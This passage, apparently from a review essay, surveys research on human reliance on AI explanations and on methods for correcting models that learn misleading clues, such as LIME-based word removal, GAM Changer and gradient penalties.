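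The doctor accepts 40 of the 100 wrong predictions, so her overreliance is at least 40% by the usual score. But accepting them was reasonable, because as far as she could tell, each had only a 5% chance of being wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the AI's, given what she knew. They give the example of two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. If one borrower repays and the other doesn't, the same decision is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other by the usual score.

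### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this with NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check but probably very slow to find. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A person can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link.

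An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if its explanations let a person tell when it is right. Suppose an AI chooses among 1,000 labels for each picture and is right 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. A person who can label 80% of pictures correctly on her own accepts the AI's right answers and labels the rest herself, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

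The same kind of explanation can let a reader verify a prediction in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer immediately. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

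A small change in the question can also make an explanation useless for checking. A valid route drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but if the drawn route crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit gives little information about the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. That seems right only if people can trust that each route is the shortest one to its exit.

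Many of the decisions in these experiments involved predictions that no one could verify in advance. Whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Likewise, even a perfect account of the model's reasoning would not settle whether the pneumonia patient will survive. An explanation may still reveal a serious fault, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such clear cases are rare.

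They also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A route that leads out of the maze proves the answer right even if the AI found it some other way. This argument doesn't apply to model-level checks, which are about what the model did.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21, they judged that the explanations did not let people verify the AI's predictions, and people with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In three more, people with the AI outperformed both, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, which included mazes and trivia questions, the explanations let people verify the predictions, and people with the AI outperformed both.

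The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and some of their decisions are debatable. They judged that the expert explanations for Bansal's law school questions did not allow verification, but in a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5's explanations of such questions helped students correct the model's errors. Whether people can verify an answer may depend as much on how well the explanation is written as on the task.

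Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without revealing the answer. For example, it might show that the model is unreliable on cases of this kind, which would lead a doctor to use what she knows about the patient. The odd explanations in the example with 1,000 predictions help in this way, because the doctor can use them to decide which predictions to check, even though they don't verify any.

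### The effort of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation therefore shouldn't reduce overreliance if checking it takes about as much work as doing the task.

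Five experiments with 731 online participants tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right in 80% of the mazes, about as often as people were in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

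The drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). The result for medium mazes is less certain, because the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in overreliance to a substantial reduction. The route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50), where finding the way out takes much longer. People could verify the answer in all three sizes, so verifiability alone doesn't explain the results. The effect seems to depend on how much work the explanation saves.

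The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted more wrong answers than participants who saw the route drawn, and about as many as those who got no explanation. In another version, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, which suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can easily see that it is wrong.

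In one experiment with large mazes, a higher bonus also led participants to accept fewer wrong answers. They earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. If the AI is wrong in a fifth of the mazes, a perfect check is worth an average of 10 cents per maze with the higher bonus but only 0.2 cents with the lower one, and few people would study a large maze for that little.

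These conditions are unusually favourable for explanations. The drawn route contains the whole solution, and anyone who looks closely enough can see a mistake, such as a route that crosses a wall. A SHAP explanation of a pneumonia prediction has no comparable sign that the prediction is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal, and that they don't know whether the results extend to high-stakes decisions or to tasks without a certain answer.

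Another approach is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. These reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also followed correct predictions less often, so at least part of the effect was a general increase in scepticism.

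Participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose a design by users' ratings. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", so it may do less for those most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

### Loan officers who avoided explanations

The maze experiments suggest that people check more carefully when a mistake costs them money. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), however, money made people less likely to want explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and were given an AI's predictions of who would default. They decided how a private American lender would allocate real loans of $10,000. According to the trial's registration, they could approve one or both of two loans. There were 2,512 participants, according to Recruiting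 News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*.

Some explanations revealed that the AI had rated borrowers as riskier because they were women or not white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation was the most profitable. However, participants whose bonus depended on whether the loans were repaid asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Their bonus was $1.00, compared with a fixed $0.50 in the other group, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*.

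Chan interprets this avoidance as wilful ignorance, since people could follow a profitable recommendation more comfortably without knowing that it depended on race or sex. The avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which supports this interpretation over simple laziness.

The explanations in this experiment helped people judge whether the model was acceptable, which many lenders are legally required to consider, but not whether a particular borrower would default. A prediction that depends on race may still be right about who will repay, so people who overrode the AI had not necessarily caught an error.

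In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when combining them with private information they already had would have improved their decisions. Chan attributes this to participants failing to think through how an explanation's usefulness would depend on what else they knew. So people may turn down useful explanations even when they have no motive to avoid them. In an Infobae article, Chan recommends that companies train staff to review explanations and record their conclusions, and reward them for doing so, because access alone isn't enough.

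### Learning what an explanation means

The doctor with 1,000 predictions can use odd explanations well only if she knows roughly how often they accompany errors. She could learn this by finding out which predictions were right, but most experiments don't give participants that information. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 gave participants outcome feedback during the main task. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases.

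Thirty cases would not be enough for the doctor even with feedback. On average, she would see about seven odd explanations, two of them for wrong predictions, and about 23 normal ones, one of them for a wrong prediction. But there is a 13% chance that she would see no errors among the seven odd explanations, and she might then conclude that odd explanations are unrelated to errors.

To compare studies, Berger and colleagues measured how much better or worse people with AI performed than people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better. They expressed this difference in standard deviations.

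| Conditions | Estimated difference (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| All results without feedback | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| All results with feedback | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) when people had explanations, but made no clear difference when they had none. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when to trust the AI, and that explanations help mainly when people have this chance.

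The evidence for this is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback uses 24 results, and its interval includes zero. Only four of the ten studies with feedback tested explanations. In one of the four, Bansal and colleagues chose models that made it easier for people with AI to outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Other studies with feedback may also have had favourable conditions. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, but they say that only experiments that vary feedback directly can show whether it causes the improvement, and none of the 74 studies did this.

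Averages over a whole session may also hide learning, because they include the early cases, before people have had time to learn. Berger and colleagues could track individual participants from case to case in three studies. People learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Feedback has to be prompt and accurate to be useful, and even then people may not learn from it. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the physicians still believed that a useless drug worked after learning the outcomes of 60 patients.

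## How are people's corrections built back into a model?

People who find a bad reason in a model can refuse to use the model, but then they lose whatever it does well. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that let people build, edit or debug a model by responding to its explanations. These methods range from crossing out a few words to checking the model's reasons case by case while it trains.

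The usual test score is a poor guide to whether a correction has worked, because removing a misleading clue tends to lower the score, as cleaning the newsgroup data did. A better test uses cases where the clue is missing or no longer points to the answer.

### Crossing out words

Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to improve the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. Each worker saw ten-word LIME explanations for ten posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. In the second round, five new workers corrected each of those, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

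Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know the pages existed. It rose more when submodular pick chose the posts than when the researchers drew them at random. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the about 200 words they removed over three rounds with submodular pick, 174 were chosen by at least half the workers.

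Since the web pages came from a different source, this is good evidence that the classifiers improved and not just their explanations. It doesn't show that the workers needed LIME, because no group crossed out words from a plain list of the most common words. The method also requires features that are meaningful individually, such as words but not pixels.

Kulesza and colleagues (2015) let people add words and change their importance as well as delete them, an approach called explanatory debugging. Their program sorts messages into hockey and baseball, and shows users every word it relies on. It estimates how typical a word w is of a topic as

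P(w) = (p(w) + F(w)) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F(w) is how often the word occurs in messages labelled with that topic, p(w) is an imaginary extra count, normally 1, and the sums cover all the words in use. Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 30 times in the hockey messages, and "goalie" accounts for one of those. Then P is 2/40, or 5%. A user who raises the imaginary count for "goalie" from 1 to 9 increases P to 10/48, or 21%, without labelling any more messages.

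In their experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages. Those who could edit words labelled an average of 47 more messages, compared with 182 for those who could only label. The word editors' classifiers still scored higher, 0.85 against 0.77 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed messages and false alarms. But the classifiers used few words. When the researchers rebuilt them with every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87. Editing words therefore seems most useful when labels are scarce. All the messages came from the same newsgroups collection, so the scores are weak evidence of whether users had removed any shortcuts.

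### Redrawing a curve

If only part of what a model learned about a feature is wrong, deleting the feature discards the correct part too. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors redraw the curves of an additive model on screen. The program shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects, and users can undo any edit.

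A physician and three researchers used it to remove the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model, so that asthma no longer lowers a patient's predicted risk. Deleting the feature and retraining might not have had the same effect, because the model could recover part of the pattern from other features that asthmatics share. The right correction may be to raise asthmatics' predicted risk above average, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from the records.

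The model also rated patients over 100 about as safe as people 30 years younger, so the team raised the older group's predicted risk to that of patients slightly younger than 100. Among 5,000 training cases, the edit affected 28 people and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Twenty-eight patients are too few to show whether the physicians or the records were right. The physicians lacked strong evidence that such patients were safer and did not want to risk denying them care, so the edit was as much a value judgment as a factual correction. Wang and colleagues point out that for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, they might lower a model's risk estimates instead.

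*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) reports scores on later patients for a model that predicts who will need intensive care again within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and a developer spent four hours inspecting the model and removed 18 of its 85 terms. Five of these concerned a blood-clotting test. The team noticed that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting, so the model's old curves no longer applied. No one had found this fault before the inspection.

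| Version of the model | AUC on held-out patients | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves for single features | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| The same with five maps for pairs of features | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| The 67 curves left after inspection | 0.680 | 0.119 |

Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that inspection improved performance, but it did so only compared with the 85-term version. The model had done at least as well before the five maps were added, and the team removed all of them mainly because it could not make sense of them. Removing the other 13 terms left the AUC almost unchanged and lowered the precision-recall score slightly, by less than its margin of uncertainty. The physicians' medical knowledge therefore made no measurable difference to accuracy in this study. The researchers also tested the model on data from an American hospital, but they retrained it there, so that test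 doesn't show whether the corrected curves would also work at another hospital.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A neural network has no such curves to redraw. A user can cross out a word in LIME's linear model, but this changes only the explanation. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) raises the problem of translating that change back into the original model.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, solved it for one kind of correction by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Someone first marks the parts of each input that should not matter. The loss is then

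L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

- The first term measures wrong answers. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to that class. The term is large when the network gives the right class a low probability.
- The second term measures wrong reasons. Aₙᵢ is 1 if the person marked part i of case n as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The derivative is the gradient, i.e. how fast the network's log-probabilities change as that part changes. If altering the pixels of a hospital tag would alter the output, and someone has marked those pixels, the loss goes up.
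- The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θ, which discourages needlessly complicated models.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. Choosing it by accuracy on validation cases, as developers usually do with such constants, would favour a weak penalty because those cases contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues penalise gradients in irrelevant places but do not reward them in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

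The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without patches. The method clearly succeeded here, but the researchers had planted the clue themselves and knew exactly where it was.

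The same loss can produce alternative models when nobody knows what to mark. The developer trains a network, marks the places where its gradients are largest, and trains another that has to avoid them. After a few rounds she has several models that may be about equally accurate for different reasons, and an expert picks the one whose reasons look best. On the digits, the second network already ignored the patches. This is a way to explore underspecification, but the expert's choice is still a model-level check, so it has all the difficulties of recognising a flawed model from its explanations.

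### Correcting a model while it learns

Teso and Kersting, in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), proposed collecting corrections during training. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, developed this into what they call explanatory interactive learning:

1. The program trains a model on the cases that already have labels.
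2. It chooses an unlabelled case, typically one where the model is uncertain.
3. It shows a person the model's prediction and an explanation.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If the prediction is right for a wrong reason, she marks the parts of the explanation that should not matter.
5. The program turns her corrections into training material and retrains the model.
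6. It repeats the process until the model is good enough or the person's time runs out.

For step 5, the program can use the loss function from Ross and colleagues, or it can make counterexamples, which are copies of the case with the same label but with the marked part randomised or replaced. If a hospital tag varies at random among copies with the same label, it no longer helps the model predict that label. Counterexamples work with any model, including those without gradients.

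The main test was on sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus. Discs of leaf lay on agar, a nutrient jelly, while a camera recorded them at many wavelengths. A network distinguished infected leaves from healthy ones with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes). Heatmaps showed that for infected leaves it relied on the agar, which reflected light differently under the two groups. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, and the researchers penalised the network for using it in any image. Because she gave one rule for all the images, the experiment only simulated the case-by-case exchange.

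| Task and correction | Accuracy with the misleading clue, before and after | Accuracy without it, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing with grey patches, three counterexamples per image | 97%, 92% (training images) | 48%, 85% |
| Horses and four other classes, penalty on the source tag | 78%, 73% | Not tested |
| Leaves, background replaced by the average background | 99%, 95% | 81%, 87% |
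| Leaves, background replaced by the average of the whole image | 99%, 95% | 50%, 82% |

Error fell where it should for the clothing and the leaves. For the horses, Schramowski and colleagues show that the heatmap no longer highlights the tag, but this is evidence only that the explanation changed. They could have tested the model itself by pasting the tag onto other photographs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari.

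The leaf result is also limited because the researchers had no independent images without the clue, so they altered the ones they had. This test shows that the network relies less on the agar, but not that it would recognise the disease in a field. The infected plants had also spent 48 hours in plastic bags, while the healthy ones were untreated. If the bags left traces on the leaves, a network that looks only at leaf tissue could still be using a shortcut. The correction failed on a second network, trained on ordinary colour images, which kept using the background whatever penalty the researchers tried.

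### Concepts and large pretrained models

Marking regions can't correct a network that relies on the wrong property of the right region, such as the sharpness of the lungs in an X-ray. To correct that, a person has to be able to name the property. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) therefore has people correct explanations expressed in concepts rather than pixels. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) adds that another large model may give the corrections instead. This would save people's time, but a model that had learned the same spurious correlation wouldn't correct it.

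Retraining a large pretrained model after every correction is rarely practical. One alternative is to adjust the features the model produces. Zhang did this to hide hospital identity in a pathology model's features, which lowered the AUC for detecting disease by about 0.02. Another is to change the model's input. *Entailer* (2022) describes a question-answering system that shows the statements from which it derives an answer. A user who spots a false statement supplies the true one and asks again, and the system stores the correction and retrieves it for later questions. The weights stay the same, so the model may repeat the error whenever the system fails to retrieve the correction. The method also assumes that the displayed statements led to the answer, which is doubtful for the reasoning traces of many language models.

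Corrections can make a model's explanations less faithful, as one training method in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* did. A person looking for a second fault then has worse information than before, which makes the next round of correction harder.

### The people doing the correcting

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested how explanations affect the people who teach a model. Their 36 online participants judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The model selected the cases where its predictions were least certain and retrained after each answer. A third of the participants saw only the case, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the case, the prediction and an explanation. Each participant judged 20 cases for a model early in training and 20 for a model late in training.

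Explanations did not produce better models. Early models gained 13.7 percentage points in accuracy when participants saw only the case and 11.8 when they saw explanations, a difference that was not significant. Late models gained nothing in any group. By then the remaining cases were so difficult that participants labelled only 54% to 59% of them correctly. (The system learned only from the labels. Participants also rated the explanations, and gave higher ratings when the prediction was right, so a future system might learn from the ratings too.)

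Explanations helped participants who knew the task well to give better labels, but led those who knew it less well to agree with the model's mistakes. Training on those mistaken labels reinforces the model's errors. The early-stage teachers who saw explanations also reported more mental work than those who saw only the case (3.00 against 2.08 on a five-point scale) and less satisfaction (3.31 against 4.23), though only people who don't enjoy demanding thinking were less satisfied. Explanations did help participants judge how much the model had improved. Those who saw explanations trusted the early model less than the late one, while the other groups did not. With only 12 people per group, all these differences are uncertain.

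People react to a model's wrong reasoning when they know the correct rule. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 participants the rule for sorting a set of simple images, then showed them a model learning to sort the images. When the explanations showed that the model had settled on a wrong rule, participants trusted it less, even though its predictions had become perfect. Most real tasks have no rule that anyone can state so exactly, so a person's correction may be wrong.

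Ross and colleagues show that a wrong correction can make a model less accurate. They made images that a network could sort by either of two equally valid rules, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the top row. Marking the corners as irrelevant forced the network to learn the top-row rule, which seems to be harder, and accuracy fell unless the network had plenty of training images. A doctor who marks an unfamiliar but genuine sign of disease as irrelevant would harm a model in the same way.

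Physicians used GAM Changer to edit a model of sepsis risk in children. The model's risk curve for fast breathing had bumps that made no medical sense. Replacing them with a straight line would have been the simplest repair, but it would also have erased a flat stretch typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast without having sepsis. The physician on the team recognised this stretch and chose a gentler editing tool to preserve it.

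Other users removed patterns they believed were real. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One wanted the scores to only rise or only fall as debt increased, and the other didn't want applicants to get lower scores for having no debt. These may be good reasons for the change, but they don't suggest that it would reduce errors. The participant who wanted a single direction also worried that the tool would let anyone impose a relationship instead of letting the model learn it from the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't stop a user from introducing a harmful bias.

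Members of the intensive care team caught themselves inventing explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they tended to defer to the model when a curve was hard to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that a different team would have removed different terms. A hospital could check this by having two teams inspect the same model separately, then testing both versions on patients from elsewhere without retraining either one.
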